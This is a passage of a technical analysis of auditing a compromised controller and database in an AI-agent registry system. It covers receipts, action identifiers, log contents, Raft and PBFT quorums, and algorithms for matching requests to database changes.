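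### Receipts for the client

A signature doesn't stop the controller from discarding a request. Alice still has her signed copy, but she could have signed it later, so the copy alone doesn't prove that she sent it. She needs a receipt signed by the controller that contains a hash of her request and the controller's answer.

If the controller issues a receipt and then drops the revocation, Alice's software can send the receipt to the verifier, which finds no matching change. The controller cannot deny having received the request. If it issues no receipt, her software knows within seconds that something is wrong, though she can't prove whose fault it is. She could avoid this by sending the verifier a copy of each request when she sends it to the controller. Either way, the method protects only users whose software keeps receipts and reports problems.

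The value of a receipt depends on who signs it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public append-only log. Of the seven other receipt projects the paper reviews, only Signet has the receiving server sign. In the rest, the signing key is held by the agent, its platform or a proxy that the operator runs.

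Sello protects an owner against a dishonest agent or operator, and it assumes that attackers do not hold the services' signing keys. In SAGA the suspect is the receiving service, so a receipt from it commits the controller to an account that may still be false. Figuera also warns that an agent that makes no call produces no receipt, and that services today have little reason to issue receipts. Receipts signed with a stolen service key can be backdated, so under Sello an owner decides whether a receipt predates the theft by the time the public log accepted it. A verifier should likewise use the recorder's clock, not the controller's.

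Kodathala's gateway issues receipts too, as QR codes that the user can forward. An average of 94% still verified across eight conditions, including compression, cropping and screenshots. But checking a receipt requires the gateway's secret key, so a user couldn't use the receipt to convince an outsider that the gateway had lied.

### Who creates the action identifier

Laws and colleagues are not quite consistent about what creates the action identifier. They write that "the verifier attaches a unique action identifier to each transaction", but also that a client's request triggers its creation, without clients having to do anything differently. The verifier reads the logs only periodically, by which time the controller may already have handled a request, so it can't label requests as they arrive. They most likely mean that the trusted web server or proxy, which collects the log for the verifier,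 creates the identifier when each request comes in.

Equipment that only copies encrypted packets cannot add an identifier to them. The identifier then has to come from the client's software or from a hash of the request that the recorder and the controller each compute. Laws and colleagues assume that the identifiers are "collision-resistant", a term normally used for hash functions, so they may have had such a hash in mind. Two identical requests would have the same hash, however, so each would also need a nonce.

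The controller has to pass the identifier to the database, regardless of who creates it. Laws and colleagues don't specify how. In the system that Tan and colleagues built, the web server puts the request's identifier in a comment inside each database query, where the database's logging code reads it. The untrusted server also labels the responses with these identifiers. This is acceptable because the verifier checks that the identifiers are unique and then reruns the requests to see whether the program produces those responses. A verifier that only compares logs depends more on the identifiers.

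A compromised controller cannot hide a change by omitting the identifier or making one up. The verifier cannot match the change to the request, so it reports the change as an injected action and, once the waiting window has passed, the request as a suppressed one.

The controller could instead swap identifiers. Suppose Alice revokes her agent while Bob adds a rule to his agent's policy, and the controller stores each change under the other change's identifier. Both identifiers are valid and each appears once, so only the contents can reveal the swap.

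Reusing an identifier is more dangerous. Suppose Alice asks to admit Bob's agent, and the controller stores one rule admitting it and another admitting Mallory's, both under her request's identifier. Collision resistance doesn't help, because the controller has only copied a valid identifier. Read literally, the formal conditions that Laws and colleagues give would allow this. They require every request to have exactly one change with its identifier and the right contents. Alice's request has one, and the condition doesn't forbid a second change with the same identifier and different contents. They also require every change to have exactly one request with its identifier, and both changes do.

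Their step-by-step algorithm is stricter. It goes through the changes in order and flags any it skips before reaching the next match, so it would flag Mallory's rule when it processed the next successful request. An implementer should follow the algorithm, or add a rule that each identifier can be used for only one change.

### What each entry has to contain

A log can list every request and still say too little about each one. *Auditable Agents* measures the two problems separately:

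coverage = actions with an entry in the log ÷ all relevant actions

fidelity = average share of the necessary fields that the log preserves, over the actions it covers.

Suppose owners change ten contact policies in an hour. The log lists nine of the changes, so coverage is 9/10. Each entry gives the owner, agent, time and result but omits the new rules and the action identifier, so fidelity is four of the six fields, or 4/6. The verifier could see that nine policies should have changed, but not whether the controller had replaced Bob's name with Mallory's. *Auditable Agents* shows that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many entries there are.

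Both measures start from actions that took place, so invented entries do not lower either score. Calculating coverage also requires knowing how many actions there were, which the log alone can't establish.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling what AI agents do, requires each receipt to contain the action and its parameters; the time; the identities of the person, service and agent; the decision and the reason for it; any approval; the outcome; and a signature. Sello's receipts contain hashes of the input and output instead of the full text. Hashes protect privacy and are enough for an owner who still has the original. But a verifier with only a hash of Alice's request couldn't work out what the database should now contain.

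For SAGA, every log entry needs the action identifier, the sender, the time of arrival and the controller's full response. For each protocol, the table lists what else an entry must contain and an attack, from the tests by Laws and colleagues, that could go undetected without it.

| Request | What the log must also contain | Attack that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| User registration | Email address, certificate, and passphrase or its hash | The controller changes the password |
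| Agent registration | All submitted details, including the contact policy and one-time keys | The controller changes the policy before storing it |
| Agent management | The agent's name and the exact new values | The database applies the update to a different agent |
| Contact between agents | The names of both agents and every key in the response | The controller hands over all the one-time keys instead of one |

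In the last attack, the controller could remove a single key from the database, so that the change looked like the change a permitted contact would make. The extra keys would then appear only in the response.

A log that stored passphrases would be valuable to a thief, so the recorder can hash each one on arrival, as the controller should. If the controller mixes a random value into the hash, as is common, the verifier needs that value to compute the same hash. It then has to keep the passphrase until it can read the value from the new database row, after which it can delete the passphrase.

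Recording users' traffic may also miss the traffic between the controller and the outside identity service. If the controller skips the check that an applicant is human, there could still be a registration request, a "success" response and a matching database row. To detect the skipped check, the operator would need to record the controller's connection to the identity service as well, or obtain that service's own log.

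## Reading database changes from several replicas

Once the request log is reliable, the verifier has to assemble an equally reliable change log from 2g + 1 database replicas, up to g of which may return false data. Replication can establish what the database stored, but not whether anyone asked for it. If Alice asks to block Mallory's agent and the controller submits a rule that admits the agent, the honest replicas all store the wrong rule, and their copies agree.

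Even replication protocols that tolerate faulty replicas have this limit. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents PBFT, which keeps the non-faulty replicas in agreement as long as fewer than a third of all replicas are faulty. Castro and Liskov point out that a faulty client can still write garbage to a shared file. Their remedy is access control, which rejects operations that the client lacks permission for. But SAGA's database receives its changes from the controller, which needs permission to write to every row, so access control would not block the false rule. Only a comparison with the request log can expose it.

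### Agreement among g + 1 copies

Laws and colleagues use a quorum rule for the database, as they do for the controller. The verifier accepts an entry when g + 1 replicas (two out of three) hold it. This rule exposes omissions as well as forged entries. If a compromised database leader discards Alice's revocation and reports success to the controller, the g + 1 honest replicas never receive the revocation. At most g replicas can then hold a copy, so the verifier reports a suppressed action.

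The accepted entries are supposed to form "a single canonical log". Laws and colleagues write that this follows directly from Raft, because Raft stores every committed entry on a quorum. The claim holds for a database that sends all its changes through Raft and whose replicas never report false data, if the verifier can tell which entries are committed.

RethinkDB, the database in their experiments, doesn't send data changes through Raft. Jepsen, a project that tests databases under failures, examined it in early 2016 and explained that it uses Raft only for a table's settings, such as which replicas hold the table and which is the primary. The primary coordinates data changes by a separate method that doesn't put changes to different rows into one overall order, so a verifier for RethinkDB would have to construct that order itself. The rest of this argument assumes a database that runs every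 change through Raft, as the design intends.

### When a stored entry counts as committed

Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader, and calls the other replicas followers. Every log entry has a position and the number of the term in which a leader created it. A majority of copies does not always make an entry permanent, even if every replica is honest. Ongaro and Ousterhout show this with five replicas:

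1. Replica 1, the leader in term 2, stores an entry at position 2 on itself and replica 2, then crashes.
2. Replicas 3, 4 and 5 elect replica 5 for term 3. It writes a different entry at position 2 in its own log and crashes as well.
3. Replica 1 restarts, wins the next election and copies its old entry to replica 3. Three of the five replicas now hold it.
4. Replica 1 crashes again. Replicas 2, 3 and 4 can now elect replica 5, because its last entry has a later term than theirs. Replica 5 then overwrites the entry that the majority held.

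To avoid relying on such an entry, a Raft leader counts copies only of entries from its own term. Committing one of these also commits every entry before it. MIT's *Raft (2) FAQ* notes that a new leader in this situation cannot determine whether the last entry in its log is committed, so it begins its term by committing an empty entry.

A verifier that counts copies on disk has the same difficulty. Replicas keep the position of the last committed entry in memory, so it may not appear in their files. But they save their current term and each entry's term, which is enough for the verifier to apply Raft's rule. It can accept an entry once g + 1 replicas hold both that entry and one from their current term at the same position or later. If it accepted entries sooner, its reconstructed state might include a change that the database later discards.

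### A leader that sends two versions

The more serious problem is a leader that sends false entries. Ongaro and Ousterhout show that entries with the same position and term in two logs contain the same command. Their proof assumes that the leader creates only one entry for each position in its term, but followers do not check this. When a follower receives a new entry, it compares the position and term of the preceding entry with its own log, but not the contents.

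Suppose three replicas have reached position 41 in term 7, and the attacker controls the leader. Entry x revokes Alice's agent, while entry y changes a detail of the agent's record but leaves the agent active. The leader sends x to follower 1 and y to follower 2. The preceding entry matches on both followers, so each stores and acknowledges the entry it received. The leader then reports position 41 as committed to both followers, and they apply different changes.

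| Leader shows the verifier | Follower 1 holds | Follower 2 holds | Entry with two copies | Replica that looks faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | y | x | Follower 2 |
| y | x | y | y | Follower 1 |

The leader can choose which entry the verifier accepts. It can also show x on one reading and y on the next, so that each version has two copies at some point. The rule still ensures that an honest replica stored the accepted entry, but here honest replicas stored both entries. If two of five replicas are compromised, the attacker could prepare three versions, because each of the three honest replicas can hold a different one and the two compromised replicas can support any of them.

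The leader shows x, so the verifier can match Alice's revocation to a stored change. An operator who trusts the majority will then reinstall follower 2, which is honest, and leave the compromised leader running. The leader can then send any data to the reinstalled follower.

The damage can also remain after the operator removes the leader. Follower 2 may win the next election, because its log ends at the same position and term as follower 1's. Raft deletes a follower's entry only if its term differs from that of the new leader's entry at the same position. Both x and y have term 7, so they remain in place. Alice's agent is now active again, even though the new leader has followed the protocol throughout.

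*T-RBFT* (2026), which proposes a replication protocol for blockchains shared by several organizations, lists this among the ways a Byzantine leader breaks Raft. Adding replicas is not enough to make Raft safe against such a leader. Tangaroa was an attempt to make Raft tolerate Byzantine faults in up to a third of the replicas. *Blockchain Consensus Protocols in the Wild* (2017) explains that Tangaroa kept Raft's basic message pattern and left out the extra rounds needed to handle a Byzantine leader, so two correct replicas could still decide on different entries.

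The claim about the canonical log could hold with special hardware. *Autonomous Membership Service for Enclave Applications* (2019) describes running Raft inside an enclave, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. An attacker who controls the rest of the machine can stop that program or cut off its messages, but can't make it send x to one follower and y to another. The attack then has the same effect as a crash, which Raft can handle. Laws and colleagues do not assume enclaves.

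### Counting the overlap between quorums

*Quorum Systems*, an essay on a 1997 paper by Malkhi and colleagues, defines a quorum system as a collection of groups in which any two overlap. If each group contains q of n replicas, two groups share at least 2q − n of them. For the quorums that Laws and colleagues take from Raft, with f standing for the largest number of faulty replicas, this gives

2(f + 1) − (2f + 1) = 1.

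One shared replica is enough if replicas only crash. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) explains why this holds for an earlier crash-tolerant protocol. The service has to continue without f replicas, since they may have crashed. But those f may only be slow, and up to f of the replicas that did take part may crash afterwards. At least f + 1 therefore have to take part, so that one of them survives with the request in its log. The argument assumes that the survivor reports its log truthfully, but in the example with x and y, the replica that the two groups share is the lying leader.

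PBFT uses larger groups. *Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols with Trusted Execution Environment* (2022) gives its requirements as 3f + 1 replicas and quorums of 2f + 1, so two quorums share at least

2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

replicas. At most f of these are faulty, so at least one is honest, and an honest replica never supports two entries for the same position in the same term (which PBFT calls a view).

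Suppose PBFT runs on four replicas, one of which may be faulty, and the leader sends entry x to one follower and entry y to the other two. Before committing anything, the followers send each other what they received. A follower proceeds only when it has matching messages from two followers, counting itself, so only the two that received y can proceed. If the leader sends a different entry to each follower, none of them can proceed, and the replicas eventually choose another leader.

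*QUANTAS 2 An Abstract, Concrete and Byzantine Simulator* (2026) simulated PBFT with replicas that send conflicting messages. PBFT committed 166 values with no such replicas and 134 with six. The corresponding Raft simulation tested only crashes, so the results can't be used to compare how the two protocols handle conflicting messages.

A verifier could get a safe overlap from SAGA's 2g + 1 database replicas by requiring more matching copies. The overlap has to exceed g, so the quorum must satisfy

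2q − (2g + 1) ≥ g + 1.

This means three out of three replicas, four out of five, or six out of seven. A database could not run with quorums this large, because g silent replicas would stop it. The verifier can use them because requests don't wait for it. If one of three replicas is silent, the verifier can wait for it to return, or raise an alarm if it is silent too long, while the database keeps running.

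As with the controller, a flaw or password that the machines share could let an attacker compromise more of them than these calculations allow. Castro and Liskov therefore recommend that each machine have a different implementation of the service and operating system, a different administrator and a different root password. In SAGA's test deployment, every database replica ran RethinkDB, so three matching copies might all be wrong because of the same flaw.

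### What the verifier should do when copies disagree

The verifier should read every replica, even after it has found g + 1 matching copies, so that it can distinguish a short log from a conflicting one. A follower whose log stops at position 40 when the others have reached 43 may only be slow, so the verifier can wait for it to catch up.

Two different entries at the same position may be left over from a crash if their terms differ, and Raft will normally remove one of them. If their terms match, they indicate a deliberately false report, a software fault or damaged storage, because crashes and delays cannot produce such a conflict in a correct version of Raft.

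The entries alone don't show which replica is responsible. If the leader and follower 1 hold x while follower 2 holds y, the leader may have sent y to follower 2, or follower 2 may have received x and recorded y instead. The verifier would read the same three logs in both cases.

If the leader signed each entry, followers 1 and 2 could show that it had signed both x and y by producing the signed entries. If y had no valid signature, follower 2 would come under suspicion. PBFT similarly uses signed messages as evidence of which request a leader assigned to a position.

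Without signatures, the operator should treat the whole database group as suspect and reinstall it. The verifier should stop accepting entries from the disputed position on, and should copy every replica's files before the reinstall destroys the evidence. The request log can then help to repair the data. If it contains Alice's revocation and no request for y, the operator can restore x. This still wouldn't show which component gave false data, since y might have come from the controller.

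Hash-chaining the change log would make disagreements easier to find. If two followers' logs split at position 41, their entries at position 42 would also differ, so the verifier could compare hashes at the latest position both logs have reached instead of comparing every earlier entry. If the followers also checked these hashes, the leader could not bring them back to a common log undetected. The chain would not prevent the split, and the verifier would still need logs from both followers to see it.

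### Reading files instead of asking the database

A compromised replica may return data to the verifier that differs from what it stores. For example, a replica that has applied an owner's new contact policy to the wrong agent could answer the verifier's queries as though it had updated the right one.

Laws and colleagues therefore suggest reading the database's files directly from disk. This bypasses the query engine, the part of the database that processes requests for data, and requires only read access to the replica machines. The wrong agent's changed policy would be visible in the files regardless of what the query engine returned.

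Their detection experiment did not test this. For simplicity, they read the database's state through queries from an approved network address, though they suggest disk reads for a production system. The verifier caught every attack, but the attacks came from a malicious controller and the database was honest, so the result is no evidence of how the verifier would handle a malicious replica. Elsewhere in their work, they carried out seven database attacks using a proxy that altered messages to and from an honest database node, but those attacks demonstrated the damage to SAGA and did not test the verifier.

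A dedicated address also makes the verifier easy to recognize, so a compromised replica could give it correct answers and give the controller false ones. The verifier might also have a hidden dependence on one machine, since RethinkDB's primary coordinates the reads that must return the latest value.

Queries can also give misleading results on a database that is working correctly. According to RethinkDB's *Consistency guarantees*, a read is certain to include every earlier successful write only with particular settings for reads, write acknowledgements and durability. Even then, the guarantee covers only single operations on single records. In the documentation's example, a query that fetches the same record twice and compares the results could return "false" because the record changed in between. A verifier that read the whole agent table while requests were arriving could get Alice's row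 from before a change and Bob's from after it, a combination that never existed in the database.

Disk reads can also be falsified, because the operating system normally delivers a file's contents and an attacker who controls it can show the verifier a doctored copy. The cloud operator could avoid this by copying the storage volume from outside the machine. But the same attacker can also change the files themselves, and the verifier then has to rely on comparing replicas.

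The method also depends on what the protocol writes to disk. Raft replicas save new entries before acknowledging them, so an honest replica's disk contains everything it has acknowledged. The protocol Liskov describes doesn't have to write its log to disk. A verifier for such a system would have to get the changes from another source, such as the network traffic between the controller and the database.

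Reading the tables is not enough either, because they contain only the current state. If the controller added a rule admitting Mallory's agent, handed over a one-time key, and removed the rule between two readings, the contact policy would be the same both times. The verifier needs the log of changes to see that the rule ever existed.

### Starting snapshots and discarded entries

To check a permission decision, a verifier needs the contact policies, counters and keys that were in force when monitoring began. Laws and colleagues propose taking a starting snapshot of the whole database from a quorum of replicas and updating it as requests are processed. Because of the lying-leader problem, the verifier should compare snapshots from all the replicas.

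The snapshots have to describe the same point in the log before the verifier compares them. Raft replicas take snapshots independently, so one may cover the log up to position 1,000 and another up to position 1,040. Each snapshot records the position and term of the last entry it includes, so the verifier can apply the next forty entries to the older snapshot and check that the result equals the newer one.

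Agreement among replicas shows only that they hold the same data. If the controller added Mallory's rule a month before monitoring began, every honest snapshot will contain it and the verifier will treat it as legitimate. The operator could ask owners to confirm their agents' policies when monitoring starts, which would be tedious but would catch the rule.

Snapshots also allow replicas to delete old log entries, which would otherwise fill their disks. A replica that has saved its state up to position 1,000 can discard the first 1,000 entries. If the verifier has read only to position 950, it loses the history of fifty changes, including any that cancelled each other out. The operator should keep entries until the verifier confirms it has read them. If a gap occurs, the verifier can compare its reconstructed state with the new snapshot to find missed changes that remain in the data, but it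 should report the period as unchecked.

A compromised leader can abuse snapshots more directly. When a follower has fallen so far behind that the leader no longer has the log entries it needs, the leader sends it a snapshot instead. If the snapshot extends beyond the follower's log, the follower discards that log and replaces its state with the snapshot. Raft gives the follower no way to check that the contents are correct. In a group of three, a compromised leader could therefore put Mallory's rule on an uncompromised follower without sending it a log entry for the rule, leaving two replicas with the false state.

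PBFT is stricter than Raft about discarding history. Its replicas create checkpoints at regular intervals, for example every 100 requests, and need proof that a checkpoint is correct before they rely on it. For a database that runs Raft, the verifier can provide a similar check after the fact. Whenever a follower loads a snapshot, the verifier should compare the follower's new state with the state the verifier has reconstructed for the same position.

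### Rolling a replica back

In a rollback, a replica returns to an earlier state. An attacker may cause one deliberately to restore a contact rule that an owner has deleted, but an operator can also cause one by restoring a backup. The old data was once genuine, so its signatures and hash chain still verify.

Even honest replicas can lose a committed change this way. Suppose that the leader and follower 1 store Alice's revocation at position 41, which commits it, and Alice receives a truthful "success" response. Follower 2 has not received the revocation yet. An operator then restores follower 1 from last night's backup without telling the group that its data is missing, and the leader crashes. Neither follower now has the revocation, and together they can elect a new leader and give position 41 to another entry.

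Jepsen found a related failure in RethinkDB. A bug allowed a replica that had left the group to rejoin under its old identity after losing its data. The replica could then vote a second time in an election, which gave the group two leaders for the same term. Each leader could accept changes independently, and the database lost changes it had already acknowledged. Reproducing the problem took long tests with repeated network failures and membership changes. RethinkDB's developers fixed it in version 2.2.4.

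The same danger arises when the operator reinstalls a compromised database replica from a trusted image. The replica should join as a new member with a new identity, so that the others do not rely on votes and entries it no longer has. RethinkDB normally assigns a new identity when it adds a replica back to a table.

To detect a rollback, the verifier should store the last position it accepted and a hash of the log up to that point. If a replica returns a different log for those positions, the hash will not match. If every replica's log ends before the stored position, the database has lost changes that the verifier had accepted. The verifier has to keep this record through restarts. If it instead took a fresh snapshot after each restart, an attacker or a careless operator could roll the whole database back while the verifier was down, and Alice's agent would be active again without triggering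 an alarm.

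## Matching requests to changes

With reliable request and change logs, the verifier can pair their entries. Each pair should consist of a request that the controller reported as successful and the database change that the request called for.

### The forward and reverse invariants

An invariant is a condition that always holds while a system works correctly. Laws and colleagues begin with an ideal invariant in which the i-th change always belongs to the i-th request. This fails under attack because a single dropped change causes every later request to be matched with the wrong change. They therefore replace it with two conditions that match requests and changes by action identifier.

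Let A be the request log, C the change log, id(a) the identifier of request a, and Δ*(a) the change that a should cause. C(W) and A(W) are the entries in C and A, respectively, that arrive within the waiting window, the short time the verifier allows for a matching entry to appear. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃! means "there is exactly one", and ∧ means "and".

Forward: ∀a ∈ A, ∃!c ∈ C(W): id(a) = id(c) ∧ c = Δ*(a)

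Reverse: ∀c ∈ C, ∃!a ∈ A(W): id(c) = id(a)

The forward invariant requires every request to have exactly one change with its identifier and the expected content. The reverse invariant requires every change to have exactly one request with its identifier.

Both invariants need to be more precise before anyone implements them. The forward invariant should cover only successful requests that are meant to change the database, since a refused request or a login doesn't change it. It should also count every change that carries the request's identifier, whatever the change contains. Otherwise the controller can reuse a genuine identifier for a second, unrequested change.

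The reverse invariant has a gap of its own, because a refused request also has an identifier. Suppose Mallory's agent asks to contact Alice's, and the controller answers "denied" but uses the request's identifier to store a rule that admits the agent. The new rule has exactly one request with its identifier, so the reverse invariant holds. The tightened versions are:

- Forward: for every successful request a that should change the database, exactly one change c in C(W) has id(c) = id(a), and that change equals Δ*(a).
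- Reverse: for every change c, exactly one successful request a in A(W) has id(a) = id(c).

Auditors check a company's accounts in the same two directions. They ask whether the recorded events happened and whether any are missing, which PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, calls occurrence and completeness. If the request log is treated as the company's source documents and the change log as its ledger, the forward invariant tests completeness and the reverse invariant tests occurrence. The forward invariant also compares contents. This corresponds to accuracy, a separate item in the international standard's list, as reproduced by ACCA, a professional body for accountants.

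A verifier that started only from database changes would never find Alice's missing revocation. Auditors face the same problem when they test whether a ledger is complete, because a sale that nobody entered can't appear in a sample taken from the ledger. ACCA tells them to start with the underlying documents and look for each one in the ledger. Its reviews of audit firms found that some had picked their sample of sales from ledger reports, and it suggested using sales orders or till rolls instead.

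The verifier should check every entry, although auditors often test only a sample. A random 5% sample would have a 5% chance of including Alice's revocation, and a program can compare all the entries with little computation. Zhao and colleagues set a similar standard for an operator who claims to log every external action. Under their standard, each entry should contain an identifier and the details that determine the action's effect, and an auditor should reconcile the log with an independent record in both directions.

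### The expected content of a change

The verifier has to work out Δ*(a) separately for each protocol.

Laws and colleagues require the stored row for a registration to match the request exactly. Taken literally, this rule would raise an alarm for every honest user, because SAGA stores only a hash of the passphrase. The verifier therefore has to convert the request into the row it should produce and compare that with the stored row. It should also check that no row existed for that user beforehand, because a registration that overwrites Bob's existing account is an altered action even if the new contents match the request.

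The contact policy in an agent's row needs particular care because, in the design by Syros and colleagues, the owner's signatures do not cover it. The owner signs the agent's name, address and keys, so another agent can detect a forged value in those fields by checking the signatures. If the controller changes the policy before storing it, other agents cannot detect the change this way, and the verifier's comparison is the main protection.

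The row may also contain values that were not in the request, such as a starting access counter or the creation time. The verifier has to calculate these or have a rule for ignoring them. An attacker can change an ignored field unnoticed, so the verifier should ignore few fields.

To check an agent management request, the verifier compares the agent's row before and after the change. The only difference must be the one the owner asked for. If Alice asks to lower Bob's budget from 15 keys to 5, the new row should show 5 for Bob, and her agent's address, keys and other rules should be unchanged. If the verifier checked only Bob's budget, it would miss a controller that also admitted Mallory's agent in the same write.

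Some requests add to a value instead of replacing it. If Alice uploads 100 new one-time keys, the correct new total depends on how many keys remained before the upload. The verifier therefore needs the earlier row, either from the change log or from its reconstructed state. If it uses the reconstructed state, that state must include every change the database made, including injected ones, or the verifier will predict the next row incorrectly.

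A request can also succeed without changing anything. If Alice submits the policy that is already in force, some databases will not record a change, and the verifier will report a suppressed action. The controller could avoid this by writing the action identifier into the row, so that every successful management request produces a recorded change.

**Contact between agents.** When agent B gets permission to contact agent A, the database should remove one key k from A's stock and lower B's counter for A by one:

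keys after = keys before − {k}

counter after = counter before − 1.

SAGA lets the controller choose which key to hand out, so the request alone does not determine the change. The verifier must read k from the recorded response and check that the same key left the stock. In one attack that Laws and colleagues carried out, the controller moved the counter by more than one step, so an agent used up its permitted contacts early. A counter that falls from 15 to 12 after one contact violates the second equation.

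If the database keeps the key stock and the counter in separate records, a single contact may produce two writes. The verifier should treat all writes that share an identifier as a single change, and wait for the whole set before comparing. If it treated each write as a separate change, it would accept one and report the other as injected.

### The published algorithm, line by line

Laws and colleagues print their monitoring algorithm as a short listing. In plain words, it does the following:

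1. Copy the database's starting contents into the reconstructed state D. Create an empty list A for requests and an empty list C for changes.
2. Add new entries from the request log to A and new entries from the change log to C.
3. Go through the requests in A in order. If a request succeeded, scan forward in C for the matching change.
4. If the scan finds the change:
   - report a violation if D did not permit the request;
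   - report an altered action if the contents of the change are wrong;
   - report every change that the scan passed over as injected;
   - apply the matching change to D.
5. If the scan finds no match and the waiting window has run out, report a suppressed action.
6. If the scan finds no match but the window is still open, leave the request for the next cycle and stop going through A.
7. If the controller refused the request, report a violation if D would have permitted it.
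8. If the cycle produced an alarm and a record exists of the traffic between controller and database, use it to find the component at fault. Then return to step 2.

The listing never removes entries from A or C. The accompanying text describes a pointer into each log that moves forward as the verifier works, and an implementer has to add these pointers. Without them, the second cycle would match the first request to the first change again and apply that change to D twice. D would show two fewer keys in stock after a single contact.

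The comparison in step 4 receives the request and the change but not D. For management requests, each entry in C must therefore contain the row before and after the change. A Raft log normally holds commands instead of complete rows, so the program that reads the log would have to construct these rows first.

Step 4 also applies an altered change to D but not an injected one, so D no longer matches the database after an injection. This mismatch can cause further alarms about later, honest requests. Laws and colleagues consider such follow-up alarms useful, because one confirmed detection is enough reason to reinstall the system. When they measured the detection rate, they filtered out repeated detections of the same attack.

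### A trace with four requests

Suppose the controller reports success for four requests:

- a1: Alice admits Bob's agent with a budget of 15 keys.
- a2: Alice revokes an old agent.
- a3: Bob sets a budget of 5 keys for Alice's agent.
- a4: Bob's agent asks to contact Alice's agent.

The database log contains c1, x, c3 and c4, in that order. Changes c1 and c4 are correct. Change x admits Mallory's agent to Alice's contact policy, and its identifier doesn't match any request. Change c3 has the identifier of a3 but sets the budget to 50. No change in the log has the identifier of a2.

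All eight entries reach the verifier before its first cycle, when the waiting window for a2 is still open. That window closes before the second cycle in the table begins.

| Cycle | Request | Result of the scan | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | Finds c1 at once, with the right contents | None |
| 1 | a2 | Passes x, c3 and c4 without a match | None yet; the cycle stops here |
| 2 | a2 | Still finds no match | a2 suppressed |
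| 2 | a3 | Passes x and finds c3, with 50 keys instead of 5 | a3 altered, x injected |
| 2 | a4 | Finds c4 at once, with the right contents | None |

The verifier moves its pointer in C only when it finds a match, which is also when it reports x. The failed scan for a2 therefore leaves the pointer where it was. If the scan moved the pointer, the verifier would pass c3 and c4 before looking for them, and it would report a3 and a4 as suppressed too.

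Most of the evidence for this algorithm concerns suppressed and altered actions. In the detection experiment, the malicious controller changed or dropped a request or response as it passed through. None of the sixteen attacks that Laws and colleagues describe is a database change made without a request, like x. The experiment therefore did not show that the verifier would catch such a change, though the trace gives good reason to expect it.

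### Where the ordered scan fails

Working through the printed algorithm by hand reveals three problems that Laws and colleagues do not discuss. The code they ran may well handle some of them.

**Reordered changes.** The scan assumes that requests and changes appear in the same order. Laws and colleagues state that they assume the controller records requests in the order they arrive and the database commits changes in that order. But their test server handled several clients at once, so a later request's change could be committed before an earlier one's.

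Suppose Bob's registration (a1) arrives first and waits for the outside identity service. Alice's revocation (a2) arrives next, doesn't need that check, and commits first. The request log then contains a1, a2, while the change log contains c2, c1. The verifier looks for a1's change, passes c2 and finds c1, so it reports c2 as injected. It then looks for a2's change after c1, finds nothing, and eventually reports a2 as suppressed. Both alarms are false, since Alice's agent is correctly revoked and Bob is correctly registered.

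If a change commits after the changes from k later requests, the verifier raises 2k false alarms. It raises k when it passes over those legitimate changes while scanning for the delayed one, and another k when it can't find them for their own requests. For example, if ten requests overtake Bob's registration, the verifier raises twenty false alarms. In that case, an operator who reinstalls the controller after one detection would be replacing an uncompromised machine.

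A longer waiting window doesn't help, because the verifier reports c2 as soon as it finds c1. Recording requests in the order of their responses would help with slow registrations, which would then appear later in the request log. It wouldn't remove the problem, because two server processes can commit their changes in one order and send their responses in the opposite order. RethinkDB, which Laws and colleagues used, doesn't put changes to different rows in a single order.

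The two windowed invariants don't require a shared order. They hold for Bob and Alice because each request has one correct change and each change has one request. The false alarms come from the way the algorithm searches.

The verifier reports an injected change only when it skips that change to reach a later match, so an injected change at the end of the log goes unreported until a later match occurs. If the controller adds a rule admitting Mallory's agent at 2 a.m. and the next successful request with a change comes at 8 a.m., the rule goes unreported for six hours. On a busy system the delay might be a fraction of a second, which is perhaps why it is easy to overlook.

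Mallory's agent could trigger the alarm itself by using the rule, because a successful contact also changes the database, but by then the agent would already have its key. Other injected changes do harm even if no later request succeeds. For example, if the controller deletes all of an agent's one-time keys, other agents that try to contact it are refused. The first refusal of a permitted contact raises an alarm, because the verifier's reconstructed state still contains the keys. But that alarm reports a wrong refusal, and the verifier reports the deletion as injected only when it matches a later successful request to a change.

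**Blocked requests.** When the verifier finds no change for a request, it waits before examining the next one. In the trace, the missing change for a2 delayed the report about a3, although a3 and its altered change were already in the logs. One such delay hardly matters with the 100-millisecond window that Laws and colleagues used.

Many suppressed requests could create a backlog, depending on when the waiting window starts, which the listing does not specify. If it starts when a request reaches the front of the queue, each suppressed request takes 100 milliseconds of the verifier's time, so the verifier can process at most ten per second. A controller that dropped twenty per second would make the queue grow for as long as the attack lasted. Starting each window when the request enters the log avoids this, because the windows then overlap.

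### Matching by identifier

The action identifier allows a simpler search. The verifier can keep one table of unmatched requests and another of unmatched changes, both indexed by identifier, and give every entry its own deadline. Matching entries from two tables by a shared value is called a join. It works as follows:

1. When a successful request arrives, look up its identifier among the unmatched changes. If a change is there, compare the contents and remove it from the table. Otherwise store the request with a deadline one waiting window ahead.
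2. When a change arrives, look up its identifier among the unmatched requests. If a request is there, compare the contents and remove it from the table. Otherwise store the change with its own deadline.
3. When a stored request reaches its deadline, report a suppressed action and remove it.
4. When a stored change reaches its deadline, report an injected action and remove it.

Refused requests never enter the table, so a change that uses the identifier of one will find no partner.

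In the example with Bob's registration and Alice's revocation, the verifier matches both changes to their requests and raises no alarm. Mallory's 2 a.m. rule reaches its deadline after 100 milliseconds, whether or not anyone sends another request. In the trace, the verifier reports a3 as altered as soon as it has read both entries, and reports a2 and x when their deadlines pass.

The join also enforces the "exactly one" part of the invariants. After the verifier matches Alice's request to a change, it removes the request. A second change with the same identifier then has no request to match, so the verifier classifies it as an injected action at its deadline.

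Giving up the shared order completely would create a new weakness, though. Suppose Alice mistakenly submits a policy that admits Mallory's agent, receives "success", and immediately sends a corrected policy. A compromised controller could hold back the first change and commit it after the second, leaving the mistaken policy in force. The join would accept both changes because each has the right identifier and contents, whereas the ordered scan would have raised an alarm.

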